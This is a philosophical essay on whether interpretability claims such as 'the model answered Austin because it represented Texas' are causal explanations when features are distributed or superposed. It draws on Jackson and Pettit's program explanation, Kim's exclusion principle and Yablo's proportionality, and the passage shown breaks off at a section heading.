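# Whether feature-level descriptions of neural networks can be causal explanations without discrete internal units

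## Features, units and the question of causal explanation

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, and they often report findings in the form "the model gave this answer because it represented X". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such a claim about Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they concluded that it had reached this answer through an internal representation of Texas. To check this, they replaced the internal activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

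It is hard to say what "the internal activity for Texas" is. A network consists of many simple units, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units matching one clean concept seem to be rare in large language models. An experimenter may therefore find no single Texas unit to switch on and off. The network more likely represents Texas as a pattern across many units, each of which also helps to represent other things. It isn't obvious that such a pattern can be the cause of anything in particular.

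The output "Austin" has some causal explanation, since the network computed it from the prompt through a long series of arithmetical steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls the complete record of those steps the "straightforward explanation" of an output, and describes it as causal and mechanistic but neither concise nor illuminating. The sentence about Texas is concise and illuminating, but it is unclear whether it is also causal.

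### What a causal claim requires

Decoding "Texas" from the network's internal activity would not be enough to show that the network represents Texas. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related point about the common practice of labelling a component by the examples that activate it most. This yields correlations but leaves out what happens after the component becomes active.

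Millière and Buckner adopt James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while all other variables stay fixed. They require more for a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the property. The Sacramento result bears on the second of these conditions, because the replacement changed "Austin" to the answer that would be right for California. If it had produced gibberish instead, it would have shown only that the activity mattered somehow.

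Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the case of refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request, to show which claims different kinds of evidence support. If some internal activity predicts refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that activity. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not yet show that the activity is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. It is harder still to establish whether a different internal state would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it has already answered, and Joshi and colleagues regard such counterfactuals as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

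"It answered Austin because it represented Texas" is a claim about a single past answer. The verdict seems a little severe for this claim, because an experimenter can rerun the network on the same prompt with one thing changed, which a doctor can't do with a patient. But the lack of a Texas unit matters here, because the rerun doesn't show whether the experimenter changed the representation of Texas and nothing else.

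Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) identifies concepts by the average causal effect of internal activations on later outputs across many contexts, according to Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). That average can be large even when the effect on the Dallas sentence is zero.

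### Units, weights and directions

A unit, or artificial neuron, holds a single number while the network runs. It computes that number by multiplying each number it receives by a weight, adding up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passing the total through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same across inputs, while the numbers in the units depend on the input.

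Suppose a layer has two units, and on some input their values are 3 and 1. The activation pattern is then the vector (3, 1), a point in a plane. With a thousand units, it would be a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed weighting of the units, and the dot product measures a pattern along a direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Along (1, 0), the pattern (3, 1) measures 3, the value of the first unit. Along (1, 1) it measures 4, the sum of the units, and along (1, −1) it measures 2, their difference. Single units are also directions, all at right angles to one another. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* points out that the vectors that seem to represent independent features are generally not at right angles.

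Elhage and colleagues work with the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, and that these representations add when features are present together. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the resulting pattern is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something in the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the thing in the network the vehicle and the property its content. In the sentence about Texas, X is a content. It is clearest to use "feature" for the property and "the feature's direction" for its vehicle.

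### Four ways of lacking a unit

When someone objects that a network has no discrete representation of Texas, the objection could mean any of four things.

The lack of a discrete unit for a feature could mean that the representation is distributed, so that many units carry the feature together and none does so alone. It could also mean that the representation is superposed, so that the same units or weights serve several contents. These are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. If three units jointly represent Texas and nothing else, the representation is distributed but not superposed. A single unit can also be superposed without any distribution, as when it stands for one feature when its input is positive and another when its input is negative.

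Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" more narrowly, only for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that in the two-unit layer, one feature sets the sum of the units and another sets their difference. Both units now help represent both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Adding 1 to each unit, for example, raises the sum by 2 and leaves the difference unchanged. This layer has no superposition in the narrow sense. Elhage and colleagues note that the same can be true of a fully distributed code, in which every neuron helps represent every input.

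Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the contrast with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A network has to represent sixteen stimuli, four shapes in four colours. It could use sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. It could use eight, four for colour and four for shape, and represent a red triangle by activating the "red" and "triangle" units together. Or it could number the stimuli in binary with four on-off units. The eight-unit code is distributed in the sense that it represents each object by a combination of independent features. The four-unit code uses as few units as possible, without regard to what the stimuli have in common, and a later unit that takes a weighted sum can't pick out most colours or shapes. Olah cautions that although a simple classifier could read "red" from the sixteen-unit code, it doesn't seem right to say that the code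 has a "red" feature.

The third possible meaning is that the representation is continuous, or comes in degrees. This is independent of the other three meanings. Thorpe's four binary units form a fully distributed representation without degrees, while a single unit that responds more strongly to sharper curves has degrees but is entirely local. Continuity is also the least worrying of the four for causal claims, since causes such as heat and pressure come in degrees.

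Context-dependence is a more serious problem. A representation is context-dependent when its pattern, or the pattern's effect, changes with whatever else the network is representing. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which may encode information by reference. Such a vector tags an item in the current text, so the same vector can refer to something else in the next text. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, mention concepts that combine nonlinearly, according to the structure of the sentence. In such cases, a direction found on one set of prompts may have a different effect on another, even if it shares no units with anything else.

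### Three features in two units

Superposition in the narrow sense is easiest to see in the smallest case. Call three features A, B and C, and give each a direction of length 1 in a layer of two units, with 120 degrees between any two:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. A later layer computes how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the pattern with that feature's direction and applying ReLU (with the bias at zero).

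| Present at strength 1 | Pattern in the two units | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the readings of B and C show interference of −0.5, which ReLU removes. When A and B are both present, each reduces the other's reading to half strength. When all three are present, the pattern is the same as when none are. So the code works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

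Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn arrangements like this one. They trained networks to compress a list of made-up features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Without ReLU, the networks kept only the most important features, as many as the layer had units. With ReLU and features that were usually absent, they kept more. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, which gives each feature two-thirds of a dimension. The researchers put the features into the data themselves, so they knew what the networks had to represent, but they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

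If an experimenter tries to intervene on B by starting with A alone and adding 0.3 of B's direction, the pattern becomes (0.85, 0.26). The readings become 0.85, −0.2 and −0.65, and after ReLU they are 0.85, 0 and 0. B's output hasn't changed, and A's has dropped. Because the three directions add up to zero, the three readings before ReLU always sum to zero, so none of them can change by itself. An intervention on a single reading therefore can't meet the interventionist condition that all other variables stay fixed.

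Replacing the whole pattern works much better. Swapping A's (1, 0) for B's (−0.5, 0.87) changes the output from 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0. How much superposition interferes with a causal test therefore depends on the intervention and on which other features are active.

### Stored and active information

The readings in the table concern the units' activations on a particular input, not the network's weights. Chris Olah, who wrote the note on coloured shapes, had earlier compared a network's weights to a computer program and its activations to the program's memory as it runs (Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*).

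In the triangle, the first unit receives A, B and C with weights 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The unit has these weights for all three features whatever the input, but the units' activity reflects more than one feature only when more than one is present. When A is present alone, the units hold (1, 0), and A is the only cause.

The same is true of Texas. Whatever connects Dallas with Texas is stored in Claude's weights even while the model is answering questions about cookery, very likely mixed in with much else. The claim about "Austin" concerns the model's activity while it answers. Showing that no weight belongs to Texas alone would not refute that claim without a further reason why mixed storage must produce mixed activity. Nor would a clean swap of activity show that Texas could be deleted from the weights without damaging the rest of the model's knowledge of geography. *A Toy Model of Interference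 Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats overlap among weights as a central obstacle to moving from an account of one output to an account of the model in general, and treats claims about a single answer as the easier kind.

### Two meanings of "discrete"

A discrete thing may be a separable physical part, like a fuse, which one can take out and put back. Or it may have a separable causal role, which means that one can vary it while holding other things constant and observe the effects.

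If books slide off a shelf because it slopes, the slope is a good causal explanation, even though it isn't a part of the shelf. Suppose two adjustable brackets set both the slope and the average height. Raising one bracket and lowering the other by the same amount changes the slope but not the average height, and this affects whether the books slide. The same arithmetic applies to the two units that carry one feature in their sum and another in their difference.

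People expect a mechanism to have separable parts, so the absence of one looks like a problem for causal explanation. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanistic explanation as identifying component parts and their interactions, with experimenters learning what a part contributes by altering it piecemeal. If the network has no separate part for Texas, there seems to be nothing to alter in this way. Any change the experimenter makes will also affect other contents, and any of them might be responsible for the new answer.

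That last worry is real, as the push along B showed, but it concerns roles. The interventionist definition is stated in terms of variables, which need not be parts. Williams and colleagues think that interpretability aims at mechanisms, but they acknowledge that some philosophers of neuroscience defend causal, interventionist explanations that are not mechanistic.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formal version of the point. They allow the theorist to carve a system into new variables and require interventions to be modular, which roughly means that one intervention can be performed without perturbing the results of others. One of their examples is a small circuit with four binary inputs. One component records whether the first two inputs match. A second records whether that comparison gives the same result as the comparison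 of the last two inputs, and outputs the answer. No component records whether the last two inputs match, but they match exactly when the two components hold the same value. Treating "the two components hold the same value" as a variable turns the circuit into one with a separate variable for each comparison, and every prediction about interventions carries over. To intervene on the comparison of the last two inputs, one sets the second component to a value that depends on the first.

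By this standard, a feature can be a cause even if it is distributed. Interference is an obstacle in proportion to its size, which in the triangle is proportional to how often features occur together.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that if the rules for re-carving a network are too loose, they may admit too many representational claims. Another objection would remain however modular the network was. The network computes with particular numbers, so a critic can grant that the Texas feature has its own role but insist that the numbers alone produce the output. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit would accept this. On their account of program explanation, a property that does not itself produce an effect can still explain it, by ensuring that something that does produce it is present.

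## The glass, the peg and the boiling water: what program explanation requires

Jackson and Pettit first developed their account for a problem about minds. What a belief is about depends partly on things outside the head, and it is hard to see how those things could help move an arm. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, traces the account from 1988 to its later extension to functional, structural and disjunctive properties in general. Jackson and Pettit gave the general argument in *Program Explanation* (1990), with examples unrelated to minds: a fragile glass, a square peg, a container of boiling water and decaying uranium.

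### Why higher-level properties look idle

The argument depends on a distinction between causal relevance and causal efficacy. A property is efficacious if the effect occurs, at least in part, in virtue of it. If a brick that was a birthday present breaks a window, the birthday present caused the break, but the window didn't break in virtue of the brick's being a present.

Jackson and Pettit start from premises that are easy to accept. A causal explanation has to cite a causally relevant property, or "a birthday present hit it" would explain the broken window. Efficacy is one way of being relevant. And a property F is not efficacious in producing an effect if there is a distinct property G for which three conditions hold together:

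- F is efficacious only if G is.
- F does not help to produce G, as an earlier link in a chain would.
- F does not combine with G to produce the effect, as two people combine to lift a piano.

When a fragile glass falls and breaks, its molecular structure makes its bonds give way under strain. The fragility can have helped to produce the break only if the structure did. But the fragility didn't bring about the structure, since the glass has both at once, and it adds no force to what the structure contributes. So the glass did not break in virtue of being fragile.

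Fragility is not identical to this molecular structure, because biscuits are fragile too and their structure is quite different. G is therefore a distinct property.

A cubical peg with one-inch sides won't go into a circular hole one inch across. The obvious explanation is that the peg is square and the hole is round. On a particular attempt, though, some bit of rigid material at a corner of the peg stops it by pressing on some bit of the board. The squareness can be efficacious only if the resistance of that material is, but the squareness neither causes that resistance nor acts alongside it to block the peg.

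A closed glass container cracks because the water inside is boiling. A few molecules strike one spot with enough momentum to break the bonds there. The water's temperature reflects the average energy of an enormous number of molecules, most of them nowhere near the crack. The motion of those few molecules is part of what the temperature consists in, so the temperature is not an earlier cause of their motion at that moment. The temperature also does not strike the glass in addition to the molecules.

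The uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. Particular atoms produce the radiation, and the fact that some atoms or other are decaying can't add to what they do.

If we also assume that a property is causally relevant only if it is efficacious, then fragility, squareness and temperature would explain nothing causally. Neither would the molecular structure of the glass, because it fails the same test when compared with the properties of the particles that make it up. The argument repeats at each level until it reaches properties with no level below them, which presumably belong to fundamental physics. Chemistry, biology and engineering would then contain no causal explanations. Jackson and Pettit think it is much more reasonable to reject the added assumption.

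### What the solution asks for

On their account, a property can also be relevant by ensuring, or making suitably probable, that some efficacious property is present. An explanation that names such a property is a program explanation, whereas a process explanation names the efficacious properties themselves. The term "program explanation" comes from computing, where a program ensures that a machine will do certain things, although electrical events cause everything the machine does.

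*Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) quotes three conditions for program explanation that Pettit set out in 1993. First, any instance of the higher-level property must non-causally involve certain lower-level properties, "maybe these, maybe those". Second, those properties, or most of them, must generally produce an effect of the relevant kind in the circumstances. Third, the ones present on this occasion must actually have produced the effect.

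The peg meets the requirement of involvement by geometry alone. Its face has an area of 1 square inch and the hole has an area of about 0.785 square inches, so if someone pushes the peg in face first, at least about 0.215 square inches of it must lie over solid board. Turning or shifting the peg changes which bits of material block it, but some always will.

The requirement about what the lower-level properties generally produce matters when one of them underlies several higher-level properties. Suppose a man touches a power line with an aluminium ladder and the current kills him. The free electrons in the metal make the ladder both conductive and opaque, and they helped to cause his death. But most properties that make a ladder opaque, such as being made of dry wood, would not have harmed him, so the ladder's conductivity is relevant to his death but its opacity isn't.

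This helps with networks, where one activation pattern may carry several contents. Suppose the activity that led Claude to answer "Austin" carried both Texas and the idea of a hot climate. The activity alone doesn't show which content explains the answer. But if other patterns that carry Texas also lead to "Austin", while patterns that carry a hot climate without Texas do not, then the climate, like the ladder's opacity, doesn't explain the outcome. A program explanation can therefore still work when contents overlap, provided that they occur separately in other cases.

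The requirement of actual production also rules out explanations that cite a structure that would have produced the result but didn't. Suppose a fragile glass is falling to the floor when someone shatters it with a rifle shot. Its structure would have made it break on landing, but the bullet broke it first. Similarly, a model might represent Texas but answer "Austin" because it had memorised the sentence from its training text.

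A program explanation doesn't have to identify the property that produced the effect. People explained broken pots by fragility long before they knew about molecular bonds. But they did need grounds for believing that something about the pot made it break, and Jackson and Pettit require such grounds. These are easy to find for a network, because it computes every output from earlier activity, and some of that activity must have produced the output. It is harder to show that the feature ensured that such activity was present.

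*Beyond Program Explanation* questions how one property could ensure another without causing it. If the higher-level and lower-level properties have separate instances, an instance of one would most naturally ensure an instance of the other by causing it. That would bring back the competition between causes that program explanation was meant to avoid.

I think the objection is weaker for the physical examples than for minds, because geometry explains how the peg's shape ensures a lower-level cause, and logic explains it for the uranium, since if some atoms are decaying, there must be particular atoms that are. For a direction in a network, the explanation is arithmetic. The earlier pattern (3, 1) measures 4 along the direction (1, 1). Suppose a later unit adds the two values, subtracts 3, and passes on 1. It would also have passed on 1 if the earlier units had held 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. A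 measurement of 4 ensures that the units hold some pair of values adding up to 4, and no signal has to pass from the measurement to the units.

If the later unit instead ignored the second value and subtracted 2 from the first, 3 and 1 would still give 1, but 2 and 2 would give 0. The measurement would still be 4 in both cases, so it would no longer explain the output. Whether a direction is relevant therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with it.

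No such arithmetic connects Texas to a set of unit values. The claim that a model representing Texas will have a high measurement along some direction is empirical, and it may hold for some prompts and fail for others. Anyone who makes a claim about features still has to explain the link between the representation and the measurement.

The examples also differ in whether the higher-level property programs for its own realisers, the lower-level states by which it is present. *Beyond Program Explanation* sets the peg and the water aside because in neither case does it do so. The motion of all the water molecules realises the water's temperature, but only a few of them crack the glass. Networks may well contain both kinds of case. A pattern across a thousand units could carry a feature while only a dozen of those units matter to a given output, and the feature could still explain the output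 as boiling explains the crack.

### What would have happened otherwise

A program explanation can be useful even to someone who already knows the process. A full account of the uranium would list the atoms that decayed and trace the radiation from each. It would not mention that if those atoms had stayed intact and others had decayed instead, there would still have been radiation. Saying that some atoms were decaying conveys this. Similarly, "the water was boiling" implies that if the molecules that cracked the glass had missed, others would probably have cracked it soon afterwards.

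Fragility is an exception. To be fragile is, roughly, to have some property or other that leads to breaking under a light blow, so it is nearly true by definition that other fragile glasses would also have broken. We learn from the explanation only that the break was due to something about the glass and not to an unusually hard blow.

Feature claims can become empty in the same way. If "the model represents Texas" meant only that the model was in whatever state leads to correct answers about Texas, the claim would explain little about why the model answers "Austin", just as fragility explains little about why a glass breaks. An informative feature claim needs a way to identify the representation of Texas that doesn't depend on those answers, such as the range of inputs that cause the activation pattern.

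### Producers at a chosen level

If the three-part test is applied strictly, only the most basic physical properties are efficacious, and nearly every explanation people give is a program explanation. Jackson and Pettit add in a footnote that the distinction can also be relative to a chosen level. Demeter explains that mental properties can count as efficacious relative to social ones, neurological properties relative to mental ones, and so on down. The account doesn't require a lowest level.

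A unit's holding the value 3 is itself a higher-level property. Electrical charges in a chip realise it, and the value fails the test against those charges just as fragility fails against molecular structure. So on the strict reading, single units are no more efficacious than patterns across many units. On the relative reading, unit values count as producers because someone has chosen to describe the network at that level. A critic who says that only the numbers in the units produce the output needs a reading on which one unit is a real cause and a weighted combination of units is not, and I can't see one.

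The chip differs from Claude in that engineers designed it so that every arrangement of charges that stands for 3 has the same effect on the calculation. Nobody designed Claude with that guarantee, so researchers have to find out whether every pattern that carries Texas has the same effect on its answers.

### A good means of producing an effect

Boiling water in a sealed glass container is a good way to crack it. Jackson and Pettit remark that a property, such as the water's boiling, can be a good means of producing an effect even though the effect does not occur in virtue of it. They would therefore not accept that a property is causally efficacious just because manipulating it produces the effect.

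Woodward's interventionist account does not need this restriction. If changing the temperature changes whether the glass cracks, with other things held fixed, then temperature is a cause. An interventionist can accept a feature as a cause on the same terms and may regard program explanation as an unnecessary concession. Program explanation is still useful in an argument with someone who insists that causes must produce their effects, because it allows a causal explanation even on that view.

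Cracking a glass container with a hammer doesn't show why an unattended one cracked. Similarly, steering a model by adding activity along a direction may change the output by a route that the model never takes on its own. The Sacramento result supports a program explanation to the extent that the inserted activity resembles what the model itself produces when it represents California. If the inserted activity was much stronger or very different, the result shows only that the experimenters found a way to change the answer.

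### Kim's charge

According to Demeter, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim said in 1998 that Jackson and Pettit's program explanation does not differ substantially from what he had called supervenient causation. On that view, one higher-level property causes another only in the sense that lower-level properties fix them both and a real causal connection holds between the lower-level ones. The higher-level properties are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects of their own. Kim granted them "informational relevance" because we can learn something about the underlying process from them, but he thought that calling this causal explanation would weaken the concept.

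This reasoning rests on Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion, which says that an event can have only one complete and independent causal explanation. Any other explanation must be part of that one, reduce to it, or describe another step in the same causal chain, unless the event had two separate sufficient causes. So if the molecules completely explain why the glass cracked, the temperature adds nothing to the explanation.

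Demeter replies that the two views assume different accounts of how higher-level properties depend on physical ones. Kim holds that the properties of a thing's parts fix all its higher-level properties. Jackson and Pettit wanted to include mental states whose content depends on the surroundings. Demeter argues that because such a state has a wider physical basis than the brain state alone, it can give the behaviour a different chance of occurring than the brain state does, and so has a causal power of its own.

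I'm not convinced by the last step. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, two physically identical people live on different planets, whose lakes contain chemically different liquids. Their thoughts are about different substances, but they reach for a glass in the same way. The wider basis changes what the thoughts are about without changing how likely the movement is.

Two networks could likewise have identical weights even if one was trained on ordinary text and the other on text from an invented world where "Texas" and "Austin" name imaginary places. They would arguably represent different things but perform exactly the same arithmetic. That is a good reason to agree with Kim that content does not itself affect the computation. Jackson and Pettit also agree, since they never claimed that programming properties are efficacious.

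It is harder to accept that such properties are merely informative. The reading on a thermometer in the boiling water carries information about the molecules, much as the temperature does. But cooling the water will save the glass, while removing the thermometer won't. Kim's phrase "informational relevance" seems to cover both the reading and the temperature, and so misses the difference that matters most to anyone who wants to prevent the crack. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from activation patterns, is like the thermometer.

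Kim could answer that cooling the water works only by slowing the molecules down. That is true, but the explanation still needs the temperature, because an account of the few molecules that cracked the glass leaves out what cooling would have done. Someone with a complete microphysical theory could work this out from all the other possible arrangements of molecules, just as someone could learn what a network would have done by rerunning it on enough altered inputs. Both methods go well beyond the record of what happened on one occasion.

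The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "causal". If Kim reserves it for causes that produce their effects, then a feature claim is not causal, and neither is the claim that boiling cracked the glass. Demeter argues that Kim's view also needs a lowest physical level, since without one every causal relation would be epiphenomenal relative to one at a lower level. I would be content with a feature claim as causal as the one about boiling.

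Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, offers a different way to resolve the competition between program and process explanations. He holds that explaining an event always means explaining why it happened instead of some alternative, and that the two kinds of explanation are compatible because they address slightly different facts. The boiling explains why the glass cracked instead of staying whole, while the particular molecules explain why it cracked at this spot instead of an inch to the left.

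This seems right to me, although it also suggests that Jackson and Pettit were wrong to describe two kinds of explanation. Ylikoski regards the two as basically similar. Explanations that cite features should therefore make the contrast explicit. The Texas feature may explain why a model answered "Austin" instead of "Sacramento", but it will not explain why the model gave "Austin" a score of, say, 14.2 instead of 14.3. Explaining that difference requires the values of the units.

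### When the realiser changes

A natural reading of "ensures" is that the effect would still have occurred with a different realiser. The peg would have stuck at any angle, and the uranium would have emitted radiation whichever atoms had decayed. One can object that this invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal relevance.

Invariance isn't sufficient for explanation. Suppose a man takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. The result is invariant, since it would have been the same with any brand, but the pills had nothing to do with it. Pettit's conditions rule out the pills as an explanation because their chemistry did not produce the result.

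These conditions do not exclude irrelevant properties, as a glass that is both fragile and blue shows. Every way of being fragile and blue is a way of being fragile, and the structure of this glass did produce the break, so the property "fragile and blue" meets the conditions even though the colour is irrelevant. Excluding it requires a further condition, that the explanation contain nothing superfluous, which philosophers usually discuss under the heading of proportionality.

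Invariance doesn't seem to be necessary either. Suppose a container is so tough that boiling water cracks it only one time in fifty, and cold water never does. If it cracks with boiling water inside, the boiling is surely relevant, even though most of the ways the molecules could have moved would have left it whole. Jackson and Pettit require only that the efficacious property be suitably probable, but it is doubtful that one in fifty is enough. Ylikoski denies that raising an effect's probability is enough to explain it, but would accept such cases as partial explanations, which is probably the best description of this one.

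I think the objection succeeds against anyone who defines relevance as invariance. It does not refute the weaker view that invariance strengthens an explanation once there is evidence that the property made a difference and that something it involved produced the effect. For example, a model might represent Texas on many prompts that ask for a capital but answer "Austin" on only a third of them. The representation of Texas could still have contributed to each "Austin" answer, but anyone who claims this should also identify what else was needed.

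### A checklist for feature claims

Anyone who says that a model answered "Austin" because it represented Texas should therefore be able to defend the following:

1. There is a way to tell that the model represents Texas other than by its giving the answer in question.
2. There are grounds to believe that some activity in the network produced the answer, even if nobody can identify it.
3. Representing Texas ensures, or makes very likely, that activity of this kind is present, and does so without causing it.
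4. In these circumstances, most of the patterns that could carry Texas would lead to "Austin" and not to the stated alternative.
5. The activity involved in representing Texas on this occasion did help to produce the answer, so that the model didn't simply arrive there by another route.
6. If the model had not represented Texas, and as much else as possible had stayed the same, it would probably have answered differently.

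The last item goes beyond Pettit's conditions, and I include it because of the contraceptive pills example. No item requires a single discrete realiser. "Maybe these, maybe those" allows for several, and a model could satisfy the whole list while representing Texas in different patterns on different prompts, each spread over thousands of units that also represent other things. Jackson and Pettit took a similar view of the connectionist networks of their time. Shared units make the last item harder to test, however.

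## The pigeon that pecks at red: which level names the cause

Being both fragile and blue met Pettit's conditions, although the glass's colour had nothing to do with the break. More such properties are easy to make up. "Represents Texas while reading English" and "represents Texas in exactly this pattern" both ensure that the relevant activity is present just as well as "represents Texas" does. If one of these three explains the answer "Austin" better than the others, there must be some further reason.

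In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo asked whether the cause was that the target was scarlet or that it was red. Bernstein, whose example has a pigeon that pecks at blue, also considers the broader answer that the object was coloured.

| Candidate cause | Keep it and vary the shade | Take it away |
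|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | She always pecks | She still pecks if the target is crimson |
| Red | She always pecks | She never pecks |
| Coloured | She doesn't peck if the target is cyan | She never pecks |

Only "red" passes in both columns. Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect, meaning that it contains just enough detail to account for the effect. "Fragile and blue" fails as the cause of the glass breaking in the same way as "scarlet", because a fragile green glass would have broken too.

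According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo held that "red" is at least the preferable answer, and also that "the scarlet colour caused her to peck" is false. The second claim is hard to accept, because drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death even though another lethal poison would also have killed him. But the weaker claim, that "red" is preferable, is enough for choosing between explanations.

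Proportionality also applies to quantities. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, imagine a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures patients at 150 mg or above. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" is too broad, since 100 mg doesn't work, and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, since 200 mg also works. The proportional cause is a dose of at least 150 mg. Similarly, if a later unit in a network becomes active whenever the measurement along some direction exceeds 3, and the measurement is 4, the proportional cause of the unit's activity is a measurement above 3.

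### Interventions and stability

Franklin-Hall (2014) explains in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that, on Woodward's interventionist account, intervening on X only has to change Y in some background circumstances for X to be a cause of Y. Tickling is a cause of laughter, for example, even though it won't make someone laugh if they are furious or in a coma. X and Y can be anything that takes at least two values, so mental states and interest rates qualify just as molecular motions do.

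Since so much counts as a cause, interventionists need ways to rank causes. One is stability, or how well a causal relationship would survive changes in background conditions. List and Menzies discuss two examples from the philosopher David Lewis. In one, shooting someone at point-blank range with a large-calibre bullet would kill them in almost any realistic circumstances. In the other, Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The disappointed rival moves to another city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Without the letter those descendants would never have existed, so their deaths depend on it. But this dependence would not have held if the rival had left a party a little earlier. Woodward thinks this instability is why people hesitate to say that the letter caused the deaths.

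Stability doesn't determine how much detail an explanation should include. In Woodward's early work, the best explanation was the one that answered the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall points out that the finer description is always better by this standard. Woodward later added a version of proportionality, which requires an explanation to give accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and only such information. "Scarlet as opposed to not scarlet" fails the first requirement because it implies that Sophie wouldn't have pecked at a crimson target. A chart with a separate entry for every shade fails the second because it distinguishes shades that make no difference to whether she pecks.

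This helps with only one of the comparisons that matter for networks. It lets an interventionist prefer "Texas" to a list of the exact values by which the network represented Texas, but not to a full account of the steps from Dallas to "Austin". Franklin-Hall notes that an account of the mechanism lets us answer every question the shorter one does, as well as questions about what would happen if the mechanism broke down. The longer account is therefore deeper by Woodward's standards.

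### When the realiser is not the cause

List and Menzies go further and make proportionality part of the definition of causation. They say that F makes a difference to G if, across relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present and absent whenever F is absent.

They apply this to an experiment on monkeys by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech. The researchers recorded from individual neurons in the parietal reach region, which encodes plans to reach for particular targets. From these recordings, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The signals were average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so one intention could have many neural realisers.

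Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, its neurons are in state N, and it reaches. It would not have reached without the intention, but if its neurons had not been in N, it would probably have had the same intention in a slightly different neural state and reached anyway. So the intention made a difference to whether the monkey reached, and N did not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one as a cause, the reverse of what Kim had argued.

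Which level names the cause depends on how the system works. If Sophie pecked only at crimson, crimson would be the cause and red would not. The higher-level property excludes its realiser as a cause only when the relation is realisation-insensitive, meaning the effect would still occur after some small change in the realiser. Both can be causes if the effect would disappear with any of the nearest alternative realisers and those alternatives are too remote to be relevant to the higher-level claim.

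Much therefore depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. On Lewis's standard theory of conditionals, no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself, so "If the model represented Texas, it would answer Austin" is automatically true of any model that does both. List and Menzies avoid this by letting other situations count as equally similar, so the conditional must hold in those too. They leave the choice of situations to context and to the practice of each science.

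The monkey experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It showed that a program could predict reaches from firing rates, but not that the monkey would still have reached if its neurons had fired in a different sequence. List and Menzies acknowledge that their argument assumes something of this kind. Researchers studying a network can test the equivalent claim by replacing a pattern with a different one that has the same content and rerunning the network.

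Jackson and Pettit would say that the monkey's intention is causally relevant but not efficacious. List and Menzies hold that the intention is a cause in the full sense and that the neural state doesn't qualify as one. Kim would object that by causation he meant production, where one thing generates another. List and Menzies answer that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, from whom he took the idea, explained what production is.

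That answer is less persuasive for a network, where later units compute their values from those of earlier ones. It would be strange to deny that the earlier values caused the output. They also pass Woodward's basic test, because replacing them with the values for California changes the answer. List and Menzies can exclude them only by requiring causes to be proportional to their effects, and the case of Socrates counts against that requirement. More plausibly, the feature and the exact pattern are both causes, and the feature explains "Austin" better if other Texas patterns would have had the same result.

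### Too many variables

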